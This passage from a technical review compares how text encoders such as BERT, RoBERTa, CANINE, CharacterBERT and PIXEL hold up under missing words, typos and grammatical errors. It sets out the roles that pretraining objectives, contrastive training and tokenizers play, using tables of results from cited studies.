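Here $\rho(\varepsilon)$ is the score at noise level $\varepsilon$ and $\rho(0)$ is the score on clean text, so the left side is the share of the clean score that the encoder retains. $A$ is the largest share that noise can destroy, and $k$ is the rate at which the loss approaches that limit. If $A = 1$, enough noise destroys the whole score, and the formula reduces to $e^{-k\varepsilon}$. In that case, with 20% of the words removed, an encoder with $k = 1.5$ retains $e^{-0.3}$, or 74% of its score, while one with $k = 9.7$ retains $e^{-1.94}$, or 14%.

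| Decay rate $k$ (with $A = 1$) | 10% of words removed | 20% removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 2.1 | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 9.7 | 38% | 14% | 2% |

### Before and after contrastive training

Before further training, the eight encoders had decay rates between 2.1 and 9.7 under word removal. The researchers then trained each one contrastively for 5,000 steps on 50,000 sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, with the second sentence in each pair following from the first. Afterwards, all eight decay rates were between 1.41 and 1.57.

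These are the shares of the clean score that each encoder retained after contrastive training, with 20% of the words removed:

| Encoder | Pretraining | Retained |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Masking | 73% |
| RoBERTa | Masking | 75% |
| DistilBERT | Masking | 74% |
| ALBERT | Masking | 75% |
| DeBERTa | Masking | 76% |
| ELECTRA | Replaced-token detection | 72% |
| XLNet | Permuted language modelling | 77% |
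| T5 encoder | Hidden spans | 74% |

The five masked encoders average 74.6% and the other three 74.3%, so the masked encoders had no clear advantage as a group. XLNet, whose pretraining uses no mask symbols, did best. I would not read much into the order, though, since only five points separate first from last.

The encoders agreed less under character noise than under word removal. The paper measures disagreement by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the retained shares across models divided by their mean, averaged over the noise levels. Contrastive training lowered it from 14.3% to 2.8% under word removal and from 29.7% to 13.0% under character noise. The trained encoders therefore varied about as much under character noise as the raw ones did under word removal.

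The paper concludes that the training objective, not the architecture, determines how a model responds to missing words. As evidence, it reports that nine ready-made text embedding models, all trained contrastively, had decay rates for word removal in the same narrow range.

E5-Mistral, an embedding model built on a 7-billion-parameter generative model, does not follow the common curve. The paper's text describes it as never trained with the contrastive objective, but the paper's inventory lists its training as contrastive. If the inventory is right, contrastive training is not always enough to put a model on the curve. The experiment also didn't test a different objective on the same SNLI pairs, so it can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

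### What the decay rates can and cannot show

There are several problems with concluding that the raw encoders were fragile and that contrastive training made them robust.

The trained encoders each lose about a quarter of their score when a fifth of the words are missing, so their similar results don't show that they are robust. It is unclear how much of that loss counts as failure, because people rated the complete sentences, and a sentence without its verb or its "not" may mean something else.

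The raw decay rates alone also don't show how much of its score an encoder retains, because that depends on $A$ as well as $k$. For the nine ready-made models, $A$ was about 1, so $k$ alone describes the curve, but $A$ was probably much lower for some of the raw encoders. If it had been 1 for all eight, rates of 2.1 and 9.7 would imply a coefficient of variation of at least 28% at 20% word removal, twice the reported average of 14.3%. An encoder with $k = 9.7$ and $A = 0.4$ retains 66% of its score at 20% word removal, the same as one with $k = 2.1$ and $A = 1$. The 14% in the first table therefore only illustrates the formula, and every raw encoder may have retained more than that.

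A more basic problem is that similarity scores are a poor measure of a raw encoder. Masked pretraining does not require the cosine similarity of two sentence vectors to match human judgements, so the clean score may be low to begin with, and dividing by a low score exaggerates losses. In an invented example, a drop of 0.10 leaves 88% of a clean score of 0.80 but only 50% of a clean score of 0.20. The paper answers this objection for the nine ready-made models, whose clean scores all lie between 0.80 and 0.88, but that answer does not apply to raw encoders.

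Under character noise, the decay rate was 12.9 for the smaller raw BERT, 24.2 for the larger one and 28.8 for raw RoBERTa, compared with 5.7 to 8.7 for the nine embedding models. RoBERTa's rate, more than twice the smaller BERT's, is more likely due to the choice of vector than to greater fragility, since RoBERTa did much better in Schick and Schütze's tests with rare words and misspellings. For the raw models, the researchers used the vector at the first position of the text. BERT's second pretraining task, judging whether two sentences are consecutive, trains that vector to represent the whole input. RoBERTa's pretraining dropped this task.

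The comparison after contrastive training is therefore more useful for judging masked pretraining, because engineers normally adapt an encoder to a task before they use it. This comparison shows no benefit from masking, but the contrastive training may have hidden one. A sentence that follows from another often leaves out some of its details, so the SNLI pairs themselves probably teach an encoder to tolerate missing words. In a separate run with BERT, the curve reached its final shape after about 200 steps. If so little training is enough, 5,000 steps could easily have erased any differences that pretraining left.

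### Why character noise separates the models

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* attributes the disagreement under character noise to the tokenizer. Removing a word leaves the other tokens unchanged, whereas changing a letter often introduces several new ones. The researchers counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the clean token sequence into the damaged one. Depending on the tokenizer, this was 0.09 to 0.11 edits per original token with 10% of the words removed, and 0.66 to 0.86 with 10% of the characters replaced.

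At equal rates, character noise disturbs the token sequence 6 to 10 times as much as word removal, and the ratio falls to about 4 at higher rates. The figure of 4 to 10 in the paper's introduction comes from this comparison. The ratio for a single edit is only roughly two or three, since one replaced character changes 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one removed word changes 1.0 to 1.7. The ratio is larger at equal rates because text contains several times as many characters as words, so a rate of 10% means many more character edits than word removals.

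There is decent evidence that the tokenizer explains why the models disagree:

- Across the nine embedding models, the coefficient of variation under character noise was 14.2%. Within two groups of models that share a tokenizer, it was 5.6% and 8.6%. (Models in the same group tend to share other things too, such as their makers and training data.)
- The researchers replaced characters in runs of 12 rather than singly, at the same overall rate. This damaged fewer words and halved the disturbance of the token sequence, and the coefficient of variation fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.
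- CANINE, an encoder that reads single characters and so has no words to split, retained 70% of its score with 10% of the characters replaced. Three subword encoders with the same contrastive training retained 49% to 55%.

The tokenizer predicts a particular model's robustness less well. Of the five tokenizers measured, T5's was disturbed the most, yet the embedding model built on T5 had the slowest decay of the nine. The kind of edit also matters. For the same number of changed tokens, removing a word moved a sentence's vector about three times as far as changing characters did, presumably because a misspelled word still carries some of its meaning.

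### Noise augmentation across models

The same paper tested noise augmentation in contrastive training. The researchers trained two copies of BERT, and for one they replaced half of the sentence pairs with pairs made up of a clean sentence and a copy of it with character noise. This lowered the decay rate under character noise from 8.4 to 6.2 and raised the share of the score retained with 10% of the characters replaced from 52% to 59%. (The fitted curve is only approximate here, since the formula with $A = 1$ would give 43% and 54%.) A mixture of character, word and keyboard noise lowered the rate further, to 5.8, and preserved robustness to missing words.

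This gain is smaller than in Krone and colleagues' dialogue system, where noisy fine-tuning recovered most of the loss. Heavier noise may explain the difference, since replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words, while Krone and colleagues misspelled 15% of words.

The researchers also fine-tuned two causally pretrained generative models from the Qwen2.5 family on two classification tasks, with and without character noise in the training inputs. The paper emphasises an improvement of up to 19 points at no cost to clean accuracy. The full results are more mixed. In each cell, the first number is accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and the second accuracy after noisy fine-tuning:

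| Model and task | Clean | 10% of characters replaced | 20% replaced | 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, AG's News | 67 / 68 | 67 / 69 | 62 / 67 | 46 / 59 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, SST-2 | 90 / 87 | 79 / 77 | 71 / 68 | 57 / 62 |
| 7 billion parameters, AG's News | 76 / 72 | 76 / 73 | 76 / 71 | 61 / 66 |
| 7 billion parameters, SST-2 | 91 / 91 | 83 / 88 | 71 / 77 | 55 / 74 |

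Noisy fine-tuning helped in all four cases when the text was almost unreadable. In two of the four, it lowered accuracy on clean text by 3 or 4 points, and accuracy stayed lower at noise levels up to 20%. For realistic amounts of noise, these results are only a weak reason to use noisy fine-tuning with models of this kind.

### ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa under grammatical errors

Testing encoders on ordinary tasks avoids the problem with similarity scores. Yin, Long and colleagues (2020) compared BERT and RoBERTa with ELMo in *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*. ELMo is an earlier encoder that was pretrained without masks. It learned to predict each word from the words before it and, separately, from the words after it.

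The eight kinds of error came from essays by learners of English and included wrong prepositions, missing articles and verbs that disagree with their subjects. These errors replace one correct token with another, so they disturb the tokenizer much less than typing errors do. One program inserted them at random, with frequencies taken from the essays. Another searched for the errors that most changed a model's answer, altering at most 15% of the tokens in a sentence.

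The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong. The MRPC task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, and the QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The last two columns are the fairest comparison because they count only examples that all the models answered correctly at first.

| Encoder | MRPC, random errors | MNLI, random | QNLI, random | SST-2, random | MRPC, chosen errors | SST-2, chosen |
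|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 10.0 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 46.8 | 33.9 |
| BERT | 3.7 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 22.1 | 30.0 |
| RoBERTa | 3.0 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 14.4 | 28.2 |

The masked encoders were usually more robust, and on MRPC the difference is large. But ELMo differs from BERT in almost every respect. It is an older type of network, it was pretrained on less text, and Yin and colleagues kept it frozen and trained a new network on top of it, while they fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa in full. Any of these differences could explain the gap. RoBERTa, which has the same basic objective as BERT but was trained for longer and on much more text, beat BERT in every column. Yin and colleagues suspect that the additional text helped, though they did not test this.

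In another experiment they did freeze all three encoders, which makes for a better comparison. They trained a small classifier on top of each layer to tell correct sentences from ones with an inserted error. With each encoder's best layer, the classifier was right 84.3% of the time for ELMo, 87.8% for BERT and 90.4% for RoBERTa. It was right only about 65% of the time on the vectors that enter the first layer, before any context is added. ELMo was not pretrained with masking, so an encoder can learn to notice unmarked errors without it.

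The masked encoders had a clearer advantage in locating the error. Yin and colleagues counted an error as located if it was at one of the two positions the classifier weighted most heavily. The classifier located 79.3% of errors with BERT, 80.3% with RoBERTa and 63.3% with ELMo. Differences in architecture may again explain the gap.

An encoder can detect an error and still be misled by it. Yin and colleagues masked the words around an error one at a time and measured how much the error reduced the probability that BERT gave to the right word. In the phrase "burden of this group of people", they changed "this" to "these". The probability of "group" fell by 0.41, that of the "of" before the error by 0.09, and that of the next "of" by 0.02. BERT used the wrong word to predict the masked word next to it, as it had learned to do with nearly every visible word in pretraining. The effect was local,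 which may be why random errors changed so few answers.

Noise augmentation also worked here. On MRPC, the chosen errors reduced BERT's accuracy to 46%. Fine-tuning on a small number of examples containing such errors restored it to 82% and barely changed accuracy on clean text.

### Masking characters in an inflection system

None of these comparisons uses the same network trained with and without masking. Wiemerslage, Yang and colleagues (2023) made that comparison on a small scale in *An Investigation of Noise in Morphological Inflection*, using German, Icelandic, Russian and Swedish. An inflection system receives a word and a grammatical label and writes the corresponding form. Given "laugh" and the label for past tense, for example, it should write "laughed".

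The study compared four networks: a Transformer (the architecture behind BERT), an LSTM (an older kind of network), and two designs with a built-in tendency to copy letters from the input word. Before the normal training, each network was pretrained to restore words with 20% of their characters masked. Pretraining used only words from the training set, so it added no new data.

The training examples in this experiment were noisy because the program that collected them from Bible translations made many mistakes. Some examples linked unrelated words, as if "wraps" were a form of "warp", and others had the wrong label, as if "cried" were the present tense of "cry". A second dataset kept these mistakes but replaced the correct examples with more varied ones from a database.

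Masked pretraining raised the Transformer's accuracy in every language and on both datasets. On average it made almost no difference to the LSTM. It made little difference to one of the two copying designs and made the other worse. The Transformer gained more when the training data contained noise, but it also gained when Wiemerslage and colleagues removed every faulty example.

I think this is the best evidence in this group of studies that masking itself can help, since the same network did better with it than without it. However, the improvement was in learning from a training set that contained errors, and the test words were all correct. The gains on clean data suggest that pretraining gave the Transformer a better starting point, as it seemed to do for translation. The experiment also has no version pretrained to copy complete words. Earlier work found that such copying helps inflection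 systems when data are scarce, so the benefit may come partly from learning to copy, with the masks adding little.

### Odd token splits in generative models

Typing errors may be harmful because they split words into strange pieces. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how three generative models with causal pretraining react to such pieces when the spelling is correct. The same text usually has many possible splits, but a tokenizer always picks the same one. For example, "cat" normally enters the model as one token, though "c" and "at" would spell the same word. The models received text in randomly chosen finer splits and text cut into single characters.

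Across 20 benchmarks, the models retained these shares of their normal scores:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion parameters | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | 73.1% | 62.0% |

All three had been through instruction tuning, a stage after pretraining in which a model learns from examples to answer requests. Versions without this stage failed completely in a similar test. When given a question split into single characters, they produced text full of odd spellings such as "haviin". Zheng and colleagues compared versions from successive stages of training and found that most of the tolerance appeared during the first stage of instruction tuning.

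They then repeated the tuning of a small Llama model with changes to find which part of the tuning mattered. The important part was a template that separates the request from the answer. As a rough measure of spelling, they used the share of output words that are among the 10,000 most common English words. This share was 0.79 with ordinary tuning and 0.07 when they joined request and answer without a template.

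The pretrained models could usually read the odd splits. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama to repeat a single oddly split word, the version without instruction tuning succeeded 90.8% of the time and the tuned version 92.0%. Neither could reliably distinguish an odd split of a correct word from a real misspelling. Zheng and colleagues propose that both versions recover the text's meaning but treat it as misspelled. On this account, the untuned model continues in the same style, as it was trained to do in pretraining, while the tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the request looks like.

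The repetition test is the part relevant to encoders, which don't write continuations. It shows that causal pretraining alone, without masking, can teach a model to recognise a word from unfamiliar pieces. BERT did poorly in the nearest equivalent, a sentence about pork in which Nayak and colleagues replaced "saturated" with its inner pieces. But the generative models are more than 60 times larger than the smaller BERT and learned from far more text, so scale may account for the difference. The repetition test is also easier than one with typing errors, because it keeps every letter in order.

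### Matched comparisons of masked and causal pretraining

Attributing any of this to the pretraining objective would require comparing masked and causal models of the same size, trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. For *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 such models, with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same English web text in the same order. They fine-tuned all the models, including the causal ones, with attention in both directions and tested them on twelve standard datasets.

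Masked models did better at classifying sentences and answering questions. Causal models matched or beat them at labelling individual words, learned more early in training and were less sensitive to the fine-tuning learning rate. For a fixed amount of computation, causal pretraining followed by masked pretraining worked best.

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, found a similar benefit when they adapted already trained masked encoders to medical text. Training causally for a period and then briefly returning to masking raised the average score by 1.2 to 2.8 points in French and 0.3 to 0.8 points in English, compared with masking throughout.

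Neither study added noise to its test data, so their comparisons do not test robustness. The closest test is one in which Touchent and de la Clergerie hid a single medical fact in a long document and had a simple classifier judge from the encoder's vector whether the fact was there. The classifier was right 62.2% of the time after the causal detour and 51.6% after masking alone, which is little better than guessing. They suggest that causal training helps because it gives every position a word to predict, whereas masking trains only a small share of positions. The test measures how well a vector preserves a detail from a long text, but all the words in that text are intact.

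Another of their results suggests that a test on misspelled text would be worthwhile. Causal training changed the first eight layers of the encoder far more than masking did, and the benefit disappeared when they kept those layers fixed during the detour. In the *BERTwich* experiments, a misspelled word first became similar to the correct one in a new layer added at the bottom of BERT. Causal training may also improve how the early layers assemble words from pieces, though nobody seems to have checked.

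Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues have published their models, so the check would only require fine-tuning them on clean text and testing them on a misspelled copy of the test data. The Ettin models, which Weller and colleagues released in 2025, would also be suitable because they come in matched pairs of an encoder and a generative model, with up to 1 billion parameters. According to Touchent and de la Clergerie, training one member of a pair on the other's objective for 50 billion tokens did not close the gap between them.

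## Encoders that read characters, bytes or rendered text

When a subword encoder fails on misspelled text, the cause could be its pretraining or its tokenizer. Several research groups have built encoders that keep a form of masked pretraining but read characters, bytes or pictures of text. If typing errors reduce the accuracy of these encoders much less than they do for subword encoders, the tokenizer probably causes much of the problem.

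### What a misspelling does to the tokens

Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, examined the tokenizer's part in the damage. They misspelled adjectives from a list of positive and negative words and grouped the results by how many of the original tokens survived. They then compared the encoder's vectors for the correct and misspelled words. They also took words that a classifier had correctly labelled as positive or negative, and checked whether it still got the misspelled versions right. These are the results for BERT:

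| Effect on the word's tokens | Example | Share of typing errors | Cosine similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word's only token is lost | "tasty" → "taaasty" | 36% | 0.29 | 56% |
| All of several tokens are lost | "stun" → "stunn" | 14% | 0.41 | 65% |
| Some tokens survive | "effectiveness" → "efeectiveness" | 49% | 0.58 | 80% |
| All tokens survive, with others added | "hilarious" → "hilariousss" | – | 0.69 | 91% |

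(The last row comes from words that people had stretched for emphasis on Twitter.)

Words with their own vocabulary entry were affected most, and 56% is little better than guessing between two labels. On average, a misspelled word was no closer to its correct form than the unrelated word "the" was, with a similarity of 0.69 in both cases. Accuracy was 74% when additional tokens were inside a word and 91% when they were at its end. RoBERTa and ALBERT showed broadly the same pattern.

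Masked pretraining did not teach any of the three encoders to undo these splits. However, Li and colleagues tested them on single words, with no context to help.

### Word vectors from characters

El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020), in *CharacterBERT*, stopped splitting words into pieces and left the rest of BERT almost unchanged. Their encoder receives one vector per word, which a small network computes from the spelling:

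1. The network looks up a vector of 16 numbers for each character. (Strictly, it does this for each byte, so a table of 263 entries covers every script.)
2. It slides 2,048 filters along the word. Each filter is a learned detector for a pattern of one to seven characters.
3. For each filter, it keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the word.
4. Further layers turn these 2,048 numbers into a vector of 768 numbers, the size that BERT uses.

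A typo leaves many of a word's letter patterns intact. "Student" contains five three-letter sequences, and "studebt" shares the first three, "stu", "tud" and "ude". A filter that responds most strongly to "stu" gives the same output for both words. This protection is partial because half of the filters span seven characters, and a single wrong letter changes most of what they cover in a short word.

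During pretraining, CharacterBERT predicts whole masked words from a list of the 100,000 most frequent words. Words outside this list are never masked, so rare words and most misspellings appear only as context. Any robustness CharacterBERT has to misspellings is therefore unlikely to come from learning to predict them.

El Boukkouri and colleagues trained a BERT model under the same conditions for comparison. Both models were trained first on Wikipedia and web text, then on clinical notes and medical paper abstracts. The robustness test used MEDNLI, in which a system must judge whether one clinical sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A program misspelled each word with a fixed probability by removing, adding or replacing a letter, or by swapping two adjacent letters.

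On clean text, CharacterBERT had a median accuracy of 84.95% over ten runs, compared with 84.25% for BERT. With errors in 40% of the test words, its lead grew to about 5 points. When the training data also contained errors, both models became more robust and CharacterBERT stayed ahead.

The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the input, since BERT predicts pieces of words while CharacterBERT predicts whole words, and hiding whole words is known to improve BERT as well. It is still much better matched than most comparisons in this field. Pretraining CharacterBERT took 55 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with 26.5 for BERT. Fine-tuning took about 19% longer on average, and the model was no slower in use.

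### Characters and bytes without a vocabulary

CharacterBERT still needs a program to divide the text into words. *CANINE* (Clark, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) removes this step too and reads text as a sequence of characters, each represented by its Unicode number.

Unicode has room for over a million characters, too many for each to have its own stored vector. CANINE instead uses eight small tables of about 16,000 rows each. For a character with number $x_i$, eight hash functions $H_1, \dots, H_8$ (fixed rules that scramble a number) each pick a row from one table, and the encoder joins the eight rows into one vector:

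$$e_i = \big[\,E_1[H_1(x_i) \bmod B]\,;\ \dots\ ;\ E_8[H_8(x_i) \bmod B]\,\big].$$

Here $E_k$ is the $k$-th table and $B$ is its number of rows. Two characters may share a row in one table, but they are very unlikely to share rows in all eight. Every character therefore has a usable vector, so CANINE needs no unknown symbol.

Sequence length is a bigger difficulty. A subword averages about four characters, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, so attention over characters takes about 16 times as much computation as attention over subwords. CANINE first applies attention within blocks of 128 characters, then merges every four positions into one, so the main part of the encoder processes 512 positions for a text of 2,048 characters.

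Clark and colleagues compared several versions with a multilingual BERT that they retrained on the same data. The scores are F1 for finding the passage that answers a question, averaged over languages:

| Input | Predicted in pretraining | Positions merged | F1 | Training examples per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subwords (multilingual BERT) | Subwords | No | 63.2 | 9,000 |
| Characters | Single characters | No | 59.5 | 925 |
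| Characters | Subwords | No | 63.8 | 900 |
| Characters (CANINE-S) | Subwords | Yes | 66.0 | 6,400 |
| Characters (CANINE-C) | Hidden words, character by character | Yes | 65.7 | 6,050 |

The second and third rows differ only in what the encoder had to predict. Masking single characters gave the worst result, presumably because they are often easy to guess from the neighbouring letters. Masked pretraining seems to require masking units large enough to carry meaning, even if the encoder reads smaller ones. CANINE-S uses a tokenizer only to choose what to mask, so engineers can discard it after pretraining.

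Reading characters made it harder for CANINE-C to memorize names. On news texts in four European languages, it scored 74.0 for finding names, compared with 87.8 for multilingual BERT, and it missed the American department store JCPenney. Adding vectors for short character sequences raised its score to 86.7. CANINE did better than multilingual BERT on Amharic. Multilingual BERT has no Amharic letters in its vocabulary, so it received only unknown symbols and produced nothing usable. CANINE reached an F1 of about 50 after fine-tuning, although its pretraining had included no Amharic either.

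In the comparison of contrastively trained encoders, CANINE was also more robust to character noise than the subword encoders.

*ByT5* (2021) describes a model that reads bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and an Amharic letter three. A byte has only 256 possible values, so 256 stored vectors are enough for every script. The model is mT5, the multilingual T5, with as few changes as possible. It is pretrained like T5, except that the hidden spans are made of bytes instead of subwords. Byte models worked better when the encoder was larger than the text generator, so ByT5 is somewhat closer to BERT than mT5 is.

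### Hidden patches of rendered text

"Studebt" looks much like "student", and an encoder that reads images of text can use this resemblance. *Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust, Lotz and colleagues, 2022) presents such an encoder, PIXEL. The text is drawn as a strip 16 pixels high and cut into up to 529 square patches. Pretraining hides 25% of the patches in runs of up to six, since a single patch often covers only part of a letter, while longer runs tend to cover words or phrases.

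The encoder receives only the visible patches. A smaller network takes the resulting vectors, adds a placeholder at each gap, and predicts the missing pixels. Let $M$ be the set of hidden patches that contain text, $x_i$ the 768 colour values of patch $i$ after normalisation, and $\hat{x}_i$ the prediction. Training reduces the mean squared error

$$L = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \frac{1}{768}\, \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2.$$

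Engineers discard the smaller network after pretraining, so the encoder never receives a placeholder. Like Meng and colleagues' MAE-LM, PIXEL therefore avoids BERT's mismatch between pretraining and use.

Rust and colleagues pretrained PIXEL on roughly the same English books and Wikipedia text as BERT. It averaged 74.1 on GLUE, against 80.0 for BERT. Its advantage appeared in other scripts. They fine-tuned both models on labelled text in each of nine languages to identify parts of speech, with these accuracies in five of them:

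| Language | Unknown symbols in BERT's input | BERT | PIXEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| Arabic | 1.8% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| Hindi | 32.6% | 86.4% | 96.3% |
| Korean | 84.7% | 60.0% | 94.2% |
| Coptic | 93.6% | 26.5% | 96.0% |

Across the nine languages, the gap between PIXEL and BERT correlated strongly with the share of unknown symbols ($r = 0.9$). PIXEL succeeded despite being pretrained on almost no text in these scripts. It could learn the languages in fine-tuning because their words remained distinguishable, whereas BERT received the same symbol for most Coptic words.

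Look-alike letters had a similar effect in English. Rust and colleagues substituted them in both the fine-tuning and the test data, for example replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а". PIXEL's accuracy at identifying parts of speech stayed above 92%, while BERT's fell to 38%. Fine-tuning on the altered text didn't prevent BERT's drop, probably because many of the substitutes became unknown symbols, which removed the spelling before the encoder could learn from it. Most other character noise had little effect on either model's ability to identify parts of speech. Both models lost accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but PIXEL generally lost less.

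The fine-tuning data contained the same kinds of noise, so these results don't show how well PIXEL handles kinds of errors it wasn't fine-tuned on. Rust and colleagues also found that PIXEL can perform poorly on text in an unfamiliar font, which isn't a problem for subword encoders.

### BERT and PIXEL on misspelled text

Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, tested robustness without noisy fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each model on 24,000 clean examples from SST-2 (film reviews) or MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and chose the version that did best on clean development data. They then tested every model on the same misspelled sentences, which contained simulated typing errors at four rates.

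At the highest rate, BERT lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy on SST-2 and 23.7% on MNLI, while PIXEL lost 3.5% and 7.2%. The comparison favors PIXEL less in absolute accuracy. The table includes RoBERTa and PIXEL-M4, a version of PIXEL pretrained on English, Hindi, Ukrainian and Chinese text, with letters drawn in pairs.

| Task and model | Clean | 5% typos | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
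| SST-2, BERT | 92.3 | 89.9 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 73.5 |
| SST-2, PIXEL | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| SST-2, PIXEL-M4 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 81.1 | 77.4 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 93.9 | 93.3 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 86.1 |
| MNLI, BERT | 76.2 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 65.5 | 58.1 |
| MNLI, PIXEL | 62.2 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 57.8 |
| MNLI, PIXEL-M4 | 64.9 | 63.7 | 63.0 | 59.1 | 56.9 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 83.2 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 67.2 |

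On SST-2, BERT leads PIXEL by 2.5 points at a typo rate of 20% and trails it by 9.1 points at 40%. If both scores change linearly between those rates, PIXEL overtakes BERT at about 24%. This estimate is rough because PIXEL scores higher at 40% than at 20%, so chance must account for differences of around a point. On MNLI, PIXEL doesn't overtake BERT within the tested range. It is still 0.3 points behind at 40%, and linear extrapolation puts the crossover at about 41%.

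For text with a realistic number of typing errors, BERT is therefore more accurate than PIXEL on both tasks, even though it is far less robust. PIXEL's low starting accuracy does not fully explain its small losses, because it also kept more of its advantage over guessing, which would give about 50% on SST-2 and 33% on MNLI. The heaviest noise removed 44% of BERT's advantage on SST-2 and 42% on MNLI, compared with 8% and 15% of PIXEL's.

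The small number of training examples may have put PIXEL further behind BERT on MNLI. Rust and colleagues fine-tuned on all 393,000 examples and obtained 78.1% for PIXEL and 84.0% for BERT, a gap of 6 points instead of 14. If typos caused the same relative losses after full fine-tuning, PIXEL would overtake BERT at a typo rate of roughly 10%. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a better-trained PIXEL might also lose more accuracy to typos.

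RoBERTa reads subwords, but it was more accurate than PIXEL at every typo rate on both tasks. Even with 40% typos, RoBERTa scored higher than PIXEL did on clean text. On SST-2 it lost 8.3% of its clean accuracy, much less than BERT and slightly less than the 9.2% that PIXEL-M4 lost. So a subword encoder can be fairly robust on this task, and reading pixels doesn't guarantee a better result. On MNLI, though, RoBERTa lost 19%, closer to BERT's loss than to PIXEL's.

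Tang and colleagues attribute PIXEL's robustness partly to the stable length of its input. At a typo rate of 40%, the number of tokens BERT received grew by about 30%, while the number of patches PIXEL received fell by about 1%. A typo changes a few patches and leaves the others nearly the same. The length explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of visual resemblance.

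They caution that their pixel and text models differ in architecture, pretraining data and training objective, so the results don't fully isolate the causes. PIXEL and BERT were trained on similar data and both learned by filling gaps, but they still differ greatly because PIXEL predicts pixels and BERT predicts tokens. The comparison does show that learning to fill gaps isn't enough by itself to make an encoder robust, because BERT learned that way too.

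### Unstable fine-tuning

These scores come only from runs in which PIXEL learned the task, which it often failed to do. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned PIXEL and BERT on MNLI with six learning rates (the size of the adjustments in training) and ten random seeds for each. They counted a run as successful if, after ten passes over the data, its training loss was below 1.0 and its training accuracy above 50%. BERT succeeded in all 60 runs and PIXEL in 33. Raising the learning rate from 0.00004 to 0.00005 cut PIXEL's successes from nine out of ten to none.

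PIXEL also needed more time and more labelled examples than BERT. In a longer experiment, seven of ten PIXEL runs learned the task, and those seven performed best after a median of 21 passes over the data, compared with 3 for BERT. With 2,000 examples from SST-2, BERT averaged 89.9% and PIXEL 65.9%. With 8,000, the scores were 91.9% and 77.9%. PIXEL was still unstable with more data. In ten runs with 24,000 examples, it learned its training set almost perfectly every time, but two runs reached only about 68% on new sentences, while the others reached 86% to 88%.

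The cause seems to be what the encoders learn in pretraining. When Tang and colleagues froze each encoder and trained only a simple classifier on its vectors, BERT reached 86.1% on SST-2 and PIXEL 66.7%. Full fine-tuning raised these to 92.3% and 85.9%. Reconstructing pixels apparently makes a sentence's meaning less accessible in the vectors than predicting words does, so PIXEL depends more on fine-tuning.

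A further experiment supports this explanation. PIXEL had repeatedly failed on MNLI with two random seeds, and in five more runs with each seed it succeeded only once. It succeeded in all ten runs when it had first been fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, and in nine of ten when it had first been fine-tuned to sort Bible verses by topic. The classifiers from the earlier tasks were discarded, so the benefit must have come from changes in the encoder.

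### Transfer to other languages

Unfamiliar languages and misspellings cause similar problems for a subword encoder, because the tokenizer cuts foreign words into pieces that had other uses in English. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on English examples and tested them on other languages without further training. The tests used XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI, and PAWS-X, in which the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases.

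| Model | XNLI, English | XNLI, five other languages | PAWS-X, English | PAWS-X, six other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76.8 | 37.6 | 93.6 | 66.4 |
| PIXEL | 65.7 | 43.5 | 89.1 | 71.1 |
| RoBERTa | 83.2 | 50.6 | 94.9 | 73.9 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 77.7 | 71.9 | 94.7 | 83.5 |

PIXEL transferred to other languages better than BERT despite its lower English scores. Its lead on XNLI was largest in French (50.2% against 38.7%) and Spanish (49.1% against 40.5%), which share an alphabet and many words with English. In Chinese, both models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, so using pixels was not enough to transfer the task to an unrelated script. On Chinese paraphrases, however, PIXEL scored 64.7% against BERT's 52.9%.

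RoBERTa again beat PIXEL on average, and the multilingual encoder was far ahead of both. Pretraining on the target languages helps much more than changing the unit of input, but doing both doesn't guarantee good results. PIXEL-M4's pretraining included Chinese, yet it scored only 40.4% on the Chinese part of XNLI, compared with 69.7% for XLM-R. Tang and colleagues attribute this partly to its weak performance on the task in English.

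### Models that differ only in their tokenizers

For a cleaner test of the tokenizer, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with different existing tokenizers but the same architecture, mixture of training texts and number of training steps. Tokens that appeared in several vocabularies also started with the same vectors. The models are generative, with causal pretraining, so this is evidence about tokenizers and not about masking.

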